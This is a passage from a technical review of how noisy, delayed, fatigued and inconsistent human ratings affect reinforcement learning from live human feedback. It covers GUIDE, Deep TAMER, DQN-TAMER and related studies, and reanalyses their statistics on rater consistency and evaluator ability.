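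A narrower window applies each rating to fewer unrelated decisions but is more likely to miss the one the evaluator meant to rate. Zhang and colleagues used a window of 0.2 to 1 second in their own version of Deep TAMER for the maze games. An evaluator who responded 1.5 seconds after the start of a half-second decision would always miss that window, and the rating would train the model only on later decisions.

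A fixed shift is therefore better when the delay is steady and known, and a wide window is safer when the delay is unknown or varies. Fatigue probably makes the delay vary more, since an evaluator whose attention drifts will sometimes notice a mistake at once and sometimes two seconds later. A short reaction test before the session would let researchers correct for a person's average delay but not for that variation.

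### Stale ratings

When an evaluator's attention lapses in GUIDE, the pointer probably stays where it was, so the lapse doesn't appear as a gap in the ratings. If an evaluator leaves the pointer at 0.6 and looks away for ten seconds, GUIDE presumably records 20 ratings of 0.6. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Those 20 are under 2% of the roughly 1,200 ratings in a ten-minute session, so one such lapse matters little, but ten such lapses would account for a sixth of the data. These ratings affect training twice, because the agent receives 0.6 for whatever it does during the lapse and the reward model also stores the same examples and learns from them. Maze episodes are so short that a ten-second lapse can easily run from the end of one attempt into the start of the next. The agent is then rewarded for standing still at a new starting point with approval that was meant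 for finding the chest.

A long run of identical ratings may mean that the evaluator has stopped watching, but it doesn't prove it. An evaluator who is satisfied with a steadily exploring agent has no reason to move the pointer. Telling the two cases apart would take extra information, such as where the evaluator was looking.

### Simulations of delay, dropout and departure

The most systematic test of these faults, in *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018), used simulated evaluators instead of people. They gave +1 when an agent moved closer to its goal and −1 otherwise. One task was an 8-by-8 maze with the goal five steps away, and in the other a taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them. The researchers then introduced delays, so that ratings arrived immediately with a probability of 0.3, one step late with 0.6 and two steps late with 0.1. In some runs the evaluators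 skipped many ratings, and in others they stopped rating permanently after 30 episodes.

They compared four learners. One ignored the ratings and learned from the environment's reward alone, with a standard algorithm called a deep Q-network (DQN). Another added each rating to the reward at the step when it arrived. The third was Deep TAMER, and the fourth was their own method, DQN-TAMER, which keeps what it learns from the environment separate from what it learns from the evaluator and combines them only when choosing an action:

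$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\alpha_q \hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h \hat{H}(s,a)\right]$$

$\hat{Q}$ is the estimated future reward, $\hat{H}$ is the predicted rating, and the weights $\alpha_q$ and $\alpha_h$ both start at 1. Each step then multiplies the evaluator's weight, $\alpha_h$, by 0.9999, which halves it about every 6,900 steps, so the agent relies less and less on the ratings.

Without delay, a learner that added the ratings to its reward outperformed one that ignored them. With delay, the two performed about the same. The delay averaged only 0.8 steps, but 70% of the ratings went to the wrong action. If the quality of one move were unrelated to the quality of the next, this would shrink the average gap between the ratings of good and bad moves to 30% of its true size. Summing future rewards could recover only part of the loss, because the learner saw only its current position or surroundings,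 which do not show how it got there.

DQN-TAMER did better in these conditions. It handled delay as Deep TAMER does, spreading each rating equally over the current step and the two before it. The true probabilities for those three steps were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the equal weights were inaccurate, but they covered every delay that could occur. An algorithm may not need to know an evaluator's exact delay if it spreads each rating over enough steps.

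Less frequent ratings slowed all the learners that used them, Deep TAMER most of all. When the ratings stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving because it had no other source of information, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the environment's reward. This is a good reason to keep an independent reward wherever one exists. GUIDE also keeps the environment's reward, but it continues to add predicted ratings after the evaluator has left, and its formula does not reduce their weight over time.

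Arakawa and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each condition and left out the extreme results, so luck is unlikely to explain the main differences. Their simulated evaluators are a weaker point because each rating that arrived was a correct judgement of some recent move, and neither the chance of skipping a rating nor the delays increased during training. They reproduce some consequences of inattention but not the way attention changes over a session. In a separate demonstration, a small robot car learned a maze from a person's facial expressions, although the software confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it shows only that learning was possible with that many errors.

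### Rating while doing something else

Evaluators may have to do other work while they rate. Someone with a powered artificial arm, for example, might have to control it and rate its movements at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, tested a version of this on a small humanoid robot. The robot moved its right arm back and forth, and the learning algorithm had to make the left arm copy it. A participant flexed a wrist to supply the muscle signal that the algorithm used as input, and pressed keys to reward or punish the result.

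Learning from the participant's ratings alone performed worst of the reward schemes they tried. They describe doing both jobs as mentally demanding and say that shifts in concentration can make ratings noisy. But they had only one participant, a healthy 28-year-old man, and did not measure the mental burden. They also suspected that their method of spreading a rating over time had contributed to the poor result.

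In a follow-up, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017), 13 participants controlled a simulated robot, rated it, and did both at once, with the three conditions in random order. People tended to give fewer ratings when they also had to control the robot, but neither this difference nor the difference in the robot's final accuracy was statistically significant. Several participants said they found it hard to concentrate on both tasks. The experiment therefore suggests that doing both overloads people, but it doesn't establish this. With 13 people, some of whom gave more than 400 ratings and others far fewer, only a large effect would have shown up clearly.

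Participants rated the robot noticeably less often whenever its right arm began to move, because they were busy adjusting their own muscles. The gaps were not random, since they came just when the learner had to make its hardest adjustment. People mostly waited until the robot was steady before they judged it.

That habit probably prevented a serious delay problem. When participants copied the robot's movements, their muscle signals lagged by about 20 time steps, which Mathewson and Pilarski give as 660 milliseconds. They did not report a delay for the ratings, but it was probably longer, since judging a movement takes more thought than copying it. The algorithm did not correct for this delay. It applied each rating at the moment of the key press, carried 1% of it forward to the next step, and gave earlier actions credit that shrank to less than a third of its size with each step back, so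 an action 20 steps earlier received almost none. A rating given during a fast movement would therefore have rewarded the wrong part of it. While the arm held still for several seconds, the delay did little harm because the action 20 steps earlier was much like the current one.

### How much of it is fatigue

None of these experiments measured fatigue. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had tried to quantify fatigue in this setting, or the effect of distraction on the quality of feedback, so they drew on research on surveys. One study found that people's answers changed greatly in the later stages of a long questionnaire, but results on distraction were mixed. Some survey participants also save effort by choosing the same option repeatedly, whatever the question, which is similar to the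 parked pointer.

Evaluators often give fewer ratings as training goes on, and fatigue is only one possible reason. They have less to correct once the agent has learned the task. They may also believe that it no longer needs praise, or their standards may have risen with its skill. Mathewson and Pilarski list both practice and fatigue as reasons why the amount and correctness of feedback might change during training. Evaluators may also get better at rating as they come to understand the task, which could hide a loss of attention in the session's averages.

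A simple experiment could separate these explanations. In the ninth minute, a researcher could replace the trained agent with an untrained one without telling the evaluator. If the number of ratings returned to its original level, the evaluator had just had less to say about the trained agent. If the number stayed low, or the ratings came later and matched the behaviour less well than in the first minute, fatigue would be a much better explanation.

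Until someone runs a test like this, the claim that fatigue adds noise to live ratings rests mostly on analogy with other monitoring tasks. The analogy is reasonable, because people tire at nearly every such task psychologists have studied, but it gives little idea of how large the effect is in a ten-minute session. It could easily be smaller than the effect of a badly chosen delay.

### Models of experts who tire

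Recent work on a different problem offers ways to describe performance that changes over time. In learning to defer, an AI system handles some cases itself and passes others to a human expert. Most such systems assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replace this assumption with a curve in which accuracy first rises as the expert warms up and then falls with the number of cases handled, $\rho$. The falling part is

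$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_{\text{mid}})}}$$

where $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the highest and lowest accuracy, $\rho_{\text{mid}}$ is the workload at which half of the decline has happened, and $k$ sets how steep it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a run of 200 cases, an expert who handles every case starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, is down to 85% after 75 and levels off near 70% by about the 120th.

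The system, called FALCON, learns to save its expert for hard cases, since each case it passes to the expert makes them slightly more tired. On all four image collections tested, it beat methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant. However, every expert was simulated to follow the assumed curve, so the results show that knowing the curve helps but cannot confirm that people follow it. The model also leaves out recovery within a session and treats the expert's errors as random.

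Mou and colleagues assume no particular shape for the curve of accuracy over time. Their system estimates the expert's current reliability from the time elapsed and whether the expert's recent answers were correct. They tested it with accuracy curves from three of the image labellers whose performance had dropped, and it raised the combined accuracy of person and machine by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a system that ignored time. Nearly all of the gain remained without information about recent answers, because the system had already learned each person's usual pattern. Information about recent answers helped more when the simulated expert had a lapse that was absent from the training data.

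Mou and colleagues based their medical test on radiologists' working weeks. When they scaled the observed pattern of fatigue to a realistic range of accuracy, the changes were too small to affect which cases the system should hand over, so they exaggerated the changes. A real decline in accuracy can evidently be too small to be worth modelling.

Researchers could in principle fit curves like these for the size of a GUIDE evaluator's momentary error or the length of the delay. This would be harder than in these studies, where the experts decide cases with known answers. The system can find out whether a radiologist was right about a fracture and lower its trust after several mistakes, but it has no correct answer to compare with a rating of 0.3 for a turn in a maze. For Find Treasure, a researcher could make a rough answer key by checking whether each move shortened the route to the chest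 or revealed new parts of the map, but many tasks don't allow such a check.

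## How consistently people rate the same behaviour

A direct way to measure intra-evaluator noise is to show someone the same behaviour twice without telling them. Yu and colleagues did this with recordings of a robot arm. Their evaluators often gave the same behaviour different ratings, even though they could take as long as they liked over each one.

### The same robot clips, rated twice

The robot had to move its gripper to a green button and press it. The researchers chose this task because anyone can follow it. They recorded six attempts by a partly trained agent, three of which succeeded, and cut them into 100 three-second clips, each showing a single movement of four or five centimetres. Ninety workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated the clips. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10.

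After the workers had rated 100 clips, the same clips played again in the same order. The workers were not told about the repeat, and three robotics experts who tried the experiment beforehand had not noticed it. The session took about half an hour, so roughly 15 minutes passed between the two ratings of each clip.

People who rated clips twice with binary feedback chose the same label both times for 76.3% of clips on average. People giving scalar feedback chose the same number both times for 25.2%. Their two ratings were within one point of each other for 58.2% of clips and within two points for 77.7%. The 77.7% figure is not significantly different from the binary result.

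To see what 76.3% implies, suppose each person has a usual opinion of each clip, and each label contradicts it with probability $e$. Two labels agree when both follow the usual opinion or both contradict it:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.763$$

This gives $e \approx 0.14$, so about one label in seven contradicts the evaluator's usual opinion. The flip rate, which compares labels with the correct answer, would be higher if some of those usual opinions were wrong, because an evaluator who mislabels the same clips every time still has perfect self-agreement.

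Many evaluators' average ratings also shifted between the two halves. The shift was more than 5% of the scale for 41 of the 45 scalar evaluators and 33 of the 45 binary ones. Random mismatches would produce some of these shifts. If a binary evaluator changes 23.7% of labels and each change is equally likely to go either way, the average would shift by more than 5% about a quarter of the time. That would account for 11 or 12 binary evaluators, not 33. Chance would probably account for only two or three in the scalar group.

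Ratings rose for 48 evaluators and fell for 26. A split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. Yu and colleagues suggest that ratings tended to rise because people expected the robot to do well at such a simple task.

With a stricter test, 27 scalar evaluators and 15 binary ones gave significantly different ratings in the second half. A small change in mood can move a rating from 6 to 7 without turning a "bad" into a "good", so this difference doesn't prove that scalar evaluators are less stable. The binary result is still striking because, for someone who uses both labels about equally, the share of "good" labels must change by at least 14 percentage points to be significant.

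Live training would probably produce less consistent ratings than these. The raters here had to rate each clip before moving on, so they couldn't be late or leave a pointer in the wrong place. But crowdworkers rating 200 very similar clips may have cared less than volunteers in a laboratory would.

### How much of the agreement is luck

Two ratings of the same behaviour can agree by chance, and this happens more often on some scales than on others. A person who labels at random, using "good" and "bad" equally often, gives the same label both times in half of cases. If they pick whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random, each equally often, there are 11 × 11 = 121 equally likely pairs of ratings. Of these, 11 match exactly, 20 differ by one and 18 differ by two, so 49 pairs (40.5%) are within two points.

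The usual correction measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

| Type of agreement | Observed | Expected by chance | Corrected ($\kappa$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary, same label | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Scalar, same number | 25.2% | 9.1% | 0.18 |
| Scalar, within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 0.44 |
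| Scalar, within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 0.63 |

On these assumptions, scalar ratings within two points are somewhat more consistent than binary labels, although the raw percentages looked equal. But the correction assumes that people use the scale evenly, and they often don't. If a scalar evaluator uses only the numbers from 5 to 10, chance agreement within two points rises to 66.7% and the corrected value falls to 0.33. Someone who gives only 4s, 5s and 6s agrees with themselves within two points every time, even if they choose at random. The binary figure is just as sensitive to this assumption. If 80% of the labels are "good", chance agreement is 68% and the corrected value is 0.26.

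We can't tell from these data which kind of feedback is more consistent without correcting for each person's rating habits. The two-point tolerance is also generous, since it counts a rating of 5 as agreeing with anything from 3 to 7. It seems safe to conclude that scalar ratings can separate clearly good moves from clearly bad ones about as reliably as binary labels can, but that the difference between a 6 and a 7 means little. For 42% of clips, the same person's two ratings were at least two points apart.

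Krippendorff's alpha is a fairer measure. It works out chance agreement from the ratings people actually gave and can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) applied it to judgements of machine translations. Sixteen students rated translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose the better of two. Self-agreement on repeated items averaged 0.40 for the ratings and 0.51 for the comparisons, a difference too small to be significant with so few people. For ratings like these, alpha is close to an intraclass correlation, so 0.40 means that stable opinion contributed only about two-thirds as much variance as momentary error (0.40/0.60).

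People rated more consistently in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) than in the robot study. They rated pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, and when the same pair came back later in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, or 5% to 8% of the scale's range. In the robot study, the average change was at least 1.4 points out of 10, or 14%. Consistency evidently depends a great deal on what people are judging, so neither figure applies directly to ratings of an agent in a maze.

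Inconsistency also matters less if the ratings still guide the learner towards the right behaviour. Yu and colleagues measured how closely ratings correlated with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate from them: the advantage (for COACH), the value of an action relative to the alternatives (for TAMER), and the action's rank among those available (for Policy Shaping, which treats feedback as evidence about which action is right). None of the three correlations differed significantly between binary and scalar feedback. With 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. Still, the p-values ranged from 0.75 to 0.97, so there is no sign that scalar ratings were worse for training.

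### Differences between people

The robot study also compared the ratings of every pair of evaluators in the same group. They differed significantly in 84.4% of pairs for scalar feedback and 58.1% for binary feedback. These percentages mostly measure how people use the scale, because the test compares one person's whole set of ratings with another's without matching them clip by clip. Two people who disagreed about every clip would count as alike if they both gave each score the same number of times, and two who ranked the clips identically would count as different if one always rated three points higher.

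In the translation study, the alpha for agreement between different people was only 0.23 on five-point ratings. It rose to 0.28 when Kreutzer and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread. So differences in how people used the scale explained some of the disagreement, but most of it remained.

These figures allow a rough estimate of where the variance comes from once differences in how people use the rating scale are removed. Agreement between people reflects only quality that everyone recognises, which accounts for about 28% of the variance. Self-agreement reflects that shared quality plus personal taste, which together account for 40%, so taste accounts for about 12%. The remaining 60% is momentary error. If live ratings have a similar mix, each person's inconsistency is a bigger problem than differences in taste. The mix may well be different, though, because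 judging long sentences with several kinds of error is quite unlike watching a character walk around a maze.

People disagree most when behaviour is neither flawless nor a complete failure. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), Yu, Fang and colleagues had 18 people rate recordings of a robot making tea on a scale from 0 to 100. At the last step of a flawless run, the middle half of the ratings spanned less than one point. It spanned 44 points when the robot had earlier dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, even though the drop did no harm. Apparently some people still marked the robot down for the earlier mistake, while others rated only the current step. In another run, the robot dropped the cup at the start and never made tea, yet the last step got an average rating of 91. A second group, who estimated how much of the task was complete, gave that step 23.

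Evaluators asked to rate how well the robot is doing can reasonably interpret the instruction in more than one way. An evaluator who switches between interpretations during a session would look inconsistent even with a clear opinion under each. People agree least when rating partial mistakes, and a learning agent spends most of its time making them.

### Similar moments in GUIDE's sessions

GUIDE's sessions contained no planned repeats, but Ji and Chen looked for accidental ones. They used a neural network called DINO to turn each recorded image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. A method called t-SNE then reduced each list to a point on a flat map, with similar images close together. If people rated similar behaviour alike, neighbouring points should have had similar ratings. For most of the 50 evaluators, there was no clear pattern of this kind, though the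 inconsistency was less obvious in Bowling than in the two maze games.

For one evaluator, Ji and Chen also picked eight clips from each game and found the closest point on the map to each, at least 100 steps away in time. The paired clips looked almost identical but had very different ratings. Ji and Chen call this strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. They think evaluators' expectations shift, so that people first reward an agent for exploring and later penalise the same behaviour because they want the agent to head for the goal.

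The pairs suggest that the evaluator was inconsistent but don't prove it, because the evaluator was responding to more than the clips contain. Each clip has three images, covering about a second and a half at two decisions a second. Suppose the character stands at a junction with half the map revealed. It may have just arrived, or it may have been pacing there for eight seconds. The images can be identical in both cases, because the map shows where the character has been but not for how long. A perfectly consistent evaluator would give 0.6 in the first case and −0.6 in the second.

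Other researchers found that even much longer clips were too short to judge. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated recordings of simulated robots. For one of the two tasks, the researchers allowed clips of up to 200 steps because 50 were too few to assess the behaviour properly.

The images may also hide differences that the evaluator could see. On the CREW platform, Zhang and colleagues shrank each frame to 100 by 100 pixels for the agent, and the stored clips presumably have the same resolution. The character takes up a small part of the frame, so an encoder built to recognise general visual content might produce nearly the same output whether the character is entering a dead end or leaving it. Each clip also comes with the agent's chosen destinations, but an image encoder can't use them. Zhang and colleagues corrected every evaluator's delay by the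 same amount, so some clips are probably paired with ratings meant for a neighbouring decision.

The flat map also distorts the data. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two always changes some of the distances between points, and t-SNE can place clips next to each other that were not neighbours in the original lists. The full data may also contain a pattern that the map doesn't show. Searching for neighbours in the original lists would be easy and would avoid this problem.

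Most importantly, the pairs of similar clips were all at least 50 seconds apart. To show that standards change over time, Ji and Chen would need to find that ratings of similar clips differ more as the time between them grows. Even then, a slow-moving pointer would make ratings a few seconds apart look consistent whatever the evaluator thought. Ji and Chen also found that agents did better when the reward model compared ratings only within short windows. This indirectly supports the idea that standards change, but the slow pointer could also explain it.

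GUIDE's reward model receives the same three images whether the character has just arrived or has been pacing, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Any difference between their ratings acts as noise in its training, whatever its cause, even when the evaluator is right both times. Better evaluators would not fix this, but giving the model a longer history might.

### When the rating ought to change

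The virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues is the best evidence that some apparent noise is good judgement. Everyone rated the same passable move by the dog on a scale from −50 to 50. The median rating was +24 when the dog had previously crossed the forbidden cells, −23.5 when it had always behaved passably, and −18 when it had behaved well. The slider returned to the middle before each rating, so nobody could leave it on an old value by accident.

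Fatigue is unlikely to explain this pattern. It can easily make people rate less often, but it is not obvious how it would make them switch from praise to punishment within three short episodes.

Both ratings can be correct. Suppose a junction in the maze has three exits: a dead end with an expected return of −8, a long way round with −2, and a short cut with 2. If the agent nearly always walks into the dead end, $V$ is about −8, and taking the long way round has an advantage of about −2 − (−8) = 6. Once the agent nearly always takes the short cut, $V$ is about 2, and the same move has an advantage of about −4. An evaluator who first praises the long way round and later criticises it is therefore giving the feedback COACH requires. Ji and Chen describe a very similar pattern, in which evaluators first reward exploration and then penalise it.

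However, the dog's history explains only about a fifth of the variance in ratings of that one move, assuming the three groups were about the same size. The rest is disagreement among people who had seen the same dog do the same things. The groups that had seen passable and good behaviour also did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence is mainly that people rate a bad learner generously when it improves.

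The experiment has limits as evidence about live sessions. Each participant saw only one version of the dog, so the results come from different people and don't track whether any one person's standards rose. Participants were also told in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, with examples, which made the comparison hard to miss. An evaluator in GUIDE, by contrast, has to notice the agent's progress over ten minutes. Later work has relied heavily on this one result. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites only MacGlashan and colleagues for the claim that trainers reward improvement over absolute performance.

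The same habit might explain part of the inconsistency in the robot study. The second hundred clips were copies of the first, so the evaluators can't have been responding to real progress, but their expectations may still have changed. Someone who expects a robot to press a button easily, and then watches it fail three times out of six, might well be more lenient the second time. That would fit the upward shift in ratings, but it would not explain why so many people's ratings shifted downwards.

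### Separating drift, fatigue and rising standards

Researchers can't tell which of these explanations is right from a session's recordings alone, because the agent improves while the evaluator tires. They would need evaluators to rate the same behaviour early and late in the session. In a maze game, they could replay a few recorded episodes, some good, some passable and some bad, between the live ones at both times. The agent would not learn from ratings of these replays. In the live episodes, one group of evaluators would watch an agent that improves, and another group would watch one that does not.

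| Explanation | Late ratings of the replayed episodes | When it should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift unrelated to the agent | All move up or down by a similar amount | In both groups |
| Fatigue | Good and bad episodes get closer together, and repeated ratings scatter more | In both groups, with some recovery after a break |
| Rising standards | All fall, and passable episodes can go from praise to criticism | Only with the improving agent |
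| Learning to judge | Repeated ratings scatter less and follow the task more closely | In both groups, mostly early on |

A changed rating can be an improvement if the rater has learned to judge better. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled texts for attempts at social influence and later relabelled some of them. Their self-agreement was low, with an average alpha of 0.44, but the paper points out that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence. Agreement among experts rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41. Agreement among non-experts stayed at 0.29, so there is little sign that their changes were improvements.

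Repeating an unchanged item prevented a wrong conclusion in a study of AI-generated research ideas. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated ideas in two waves, and between the waves the researchers tuned an AI system to match the first wave's judgements. The AI's new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than its old ones, but the score of an unchanged human-written idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period, so the apparent improvement was no larger than the drift in the judges' ratings.

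A few replays per person would be enough to measure the average drift, but not each individual's. Assuming the illustrative error variance of 0.08 on GUIDE's scale, and counting each replayed episode as one independent rating, detecting a drift of 0.2 with 80% probability requires about 32 early and 32 late ratings. With 50 evaluators in each group, one early and one late replay per person would be enough, or somewhat more if people drift by very different amounts. Measuring a single evaluator's drift would require that person to rate all 64 episodes, which at up to 15 seconds each could take 16 minutes, longer than the training session itself.

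## Differences in ability between evaluators

Some people may be better than others at training an agent. The main evidence comes from the GUIDE study, in which Zhang and colleagues gave all 50 evaluators six short cognitive tests before the training sessions, then compared each person's scores with their agents' performance. People with higher scores tended to train better agents. The reason is much less clear, because the study didn't measure how noisy anyone's ratings were.

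### The six tests

| Test | What the participant does | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eye alignment | Lines up a ball on the left of the screen with a target on the right | Distance from the correct position |
| Reflex | Clicks when the screen turns from yellow to green | Response time |
| Theory of behaviour | Watches a ball move in a pattern, then predicts where it will be a second after a pause | Distance from the correct position |
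| Mental rotation | Finds the one piece out of three that can't be rotated to match a target | Share of correct answers |
| Mental fitting | Finds the one piece out of three that fits together with a target | Share of correct answers |
| Spatial mapping | Watches a video of an agent exploring a maze with a limited view, then picks out the maze from three | Share of correct answers |

Each test had six trials. The CREW study used the same tests, and participants were told they would take about seven minutes in total. Tests this short measure an ability only roughly. On each of the three multiple-choice tests, someone who guesses every answer has about a one in ten chance of getting at least four of the six right.

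Each participant then trained agents in Bowling, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. In Hide-and-Seek, the agent searches a maze for another character, which moves away when the agent gets close.

### How the agents did

Zhang and colleagues report results for the 15 people with the highest test scores and for all 50 people. On average, the top 15 trained better agents. Their agents came closer to the performance of agents trained on a reward that experts had designed for the two maze games. An agent receives this reward for exploring until it sees its target and then for approaching it.

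This comparison understates the effect of a high score because the average for all 50 people includes the top 15. If the top 15 people's agents beat that average by 7 percentage points, they beat the other 35 people's agents by 10.

In the maze games, GUIDE's agents reached success rates up to 30 percentage points higher than the same algorithm without ratings, and up to 50 points higher than a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers adapted to these tasks. These figures seem to describe the top 15 evaluators. Across all 50 evaluators, the lead over Deep TAMER was up to 40 points. GUIDE also matched the algorithms without ratings in half the training time. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

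"Up to" means these are the largest gaps, so the typical gain was smaller. The Duke University Pratt School of Engineering press release *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024) describes the 30% as a gain over other methods that use human feedback, but the paper reports it as the gain over learning without human feedback.

The lead over Deep TAMER also doesn't show that GUIDE's evaluators gave better ratings. A poor evaluator should do less damage in GUIDE, because its agents don't depend on ratings alone. This may be one reason even the average for all 50 evaluators was well above the result without ratings.

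Zhang and colleagues also plot the share of evaluators whose agents reached various scores after 2, 6, 10 and 20 minutes. In both maze games, more evaluators reached these scores with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER. In Bowling, the shares were similar. They interpret these results as robustness to differences between evaluators, but a method can raise the shares without reducing those differences. For example, if one method's agents average 60% success and another's average 40%, both with a standard deviation of 15 points between evaluators, about 75% of evaluators reach 50% success with the first method and 25% with the second. A direct test of robustness would compare the spread of results between evaluators under each method.

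### A correlation of 7.522

Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 (p = 0.001) between evaluators' test ranking and their agents' performance. This number must be an error, because a Pearson correlation can't be larger than 1. It appears in both the preprint and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

The obvious guess is a misplaced decimal point, but 0.7522 doesn't fit the p-value. For a correlation $r$ among $n$ people, the test statistic is

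$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.7522$ and $n = 50$, $t$ is about 7.9, and the p-value would be far below one in a million. A p-value of 0.001 with 50 people corresponds to $t \approx 3.5$, and therefore to a correlation of about 0.45. (A correlation of 0.7522 would give roughly the right p-value with 15 people, the size of the top group, but this may be a coincidence.)

The figure 7.522 seems more likely to be the slope of a regression line, which can be any size. Zhang and colleagues describe their results for the CREW study as "correlation coefficients from linear regression", which suggests that they don't distinguish correlation coefficients from regression slopes. A slope of 7.522 could mean, for example, that an agent's total score rises by about 7.5 points for each standard deviation in the evaluator's test score.

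If the p-value is correct, the correlation was probably about 0.45. With 50 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.65, so the link could be weak or quite strong. At 0.45, test scores account for about a fifth of the variance in agents' performance. If scores and performance are both normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the top 15 scorers would train a better agent than a randomly chosen person from the other 35 about 71% of the time. Selecting evaluators with these tests would therefore reject many people who would have trained good agents.

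### Which abilities matter

Zhang and colleagues found that mental rotation and mental fitting best predicted overall success. People with faster reflexes also trained better agents in Hide-and-Seek.

The CREW study comes closest to a replication. In it, 50 people took the same tests and trained agents in the same three games, but with the adapted Deep TAMER and buttons for positive and negative feedback. Again, the top 15 trained better agents than the group as a whole. Find Treasure results correlated significantly with theory of behaviour, mental rotation and mental fitting. Hide-and-Seek results correlated with reflexes, and the total over all three games correlated with mental rotation, mental fitting and the overall test score.

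The same laboratory ran both studies and may have used the same 50 people. If the participants were different, the agreement between the studies is good evidence that the link is real. If they were the same, the agreement is weaker evidence, because an unusual group of participants could have produced the same misleading pattern twice. Good luck in a single training run still couldn't explain both results, since each person's agents came from separate runs.

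Five tests and an overall score, each compared with three games and a total, make 24 correlations. If there were no real links, about one of them would still be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe seven as significant, but these overlap because the total contains the three games and the overall score contains the individual tests. Without the total and the overall score, four of 15 correlations are significant, where chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. If the 15 were independent, four or more would be significant by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The true probability is higher because rotation and fitting are similar tests, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

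Individual correlations are less secure than the overall link. The Bonferroni correction, a strict but simple method, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If GUIDE's analysis included all six tests, it had 28 correlations, and the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0018. The overall link, with a p-value of 0.001, remains significant. But with 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to pass the corrected threshold, compared with 0.28 for the ordinary one.

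The evidence for the ranking of the tests is even weaker. Concluding that mental rotation predicts success better than eye alignment does requires testing the difference between their correlations with success. In a group of 50, even correlations of 0.45 and 0.25 would usually not differ significantly. Rotation and fitting may have ranked highest partly by chance, and a new group of evaluators could easily produce a different order.

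The CREW study could not show whether the spatial mapping test predicts anything, although it looks like the most relevant test for a maze game. Zhang and colleagues removed outliers, found that the remaining participants had all done equally well on this test, and dropped it. The rule for outliers may have caused this. It removes scores more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) above or below that middle half. If at least three-quarters of the participants got all six questions right, the interquartile range is zero, and anyone who made a single mistake counts as an outlier. A harder version of the test might have been the best predictor.

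### Luck in training

Agents trained by different people also differ by chance. A reinforcement learning algorithm starts from random network weights and tries random actions, and one early success can change what it learns afterwards. In the GUIDE study, each person's result on a task seems to come from a single training run.

Measuring an agent's performance adds more randomness. Zhang and colleagues tested each saved version of a maze agent on 100 episodes. If an agent succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Two such agents would differ in measured success rate by more than 10 points about one time in six. Bowling results could be noisier, since they come from one game of ten rolls. If the number of pins knocked down per roll has a standard deviation of 3, the game score has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. For comparison,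 the top 15 in the CREW study beat the algorithms without ratings by an average of 10 points in Bowling.

If these sources of variation are independent, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{agents}} = \sigma^2_{\text{evaluator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{training}} + \sigma^2_{\text{testing}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the 50 agents' success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, of which training luck contributes 10 and testing 5. The evaluators then contribute $\sqrt{225 - 100 - 25} = 10$ points and account for 44% of the variance. If training luck contributed 14 points instead, the evaluators would account for less than 2%.

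Agents trained without ratings could in principle show how much agents differ by luck alone, since no evaluator influences them. But researchers usually train only a few. Zhang and colleagues used five in their analysis of how quickly agents explore the maze, and a standard deviation estimated from five runs is off by a third or more about one time in three. Luck may also matter more without ratings, because agents must then find the chest by chance before they learn much.

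Luck doesn't explain away the link with test scores, however. Random variation in the agents is as likely to favour low scorers as high scorers, so on average it makes a real correlation look smaller. The roughness of the tests does the same. If evaluators account for 44% of the variance in performance, and 60% of the variance in test scores reflects real ability, the standard correction gives

$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.60}} \approx 0.88$$

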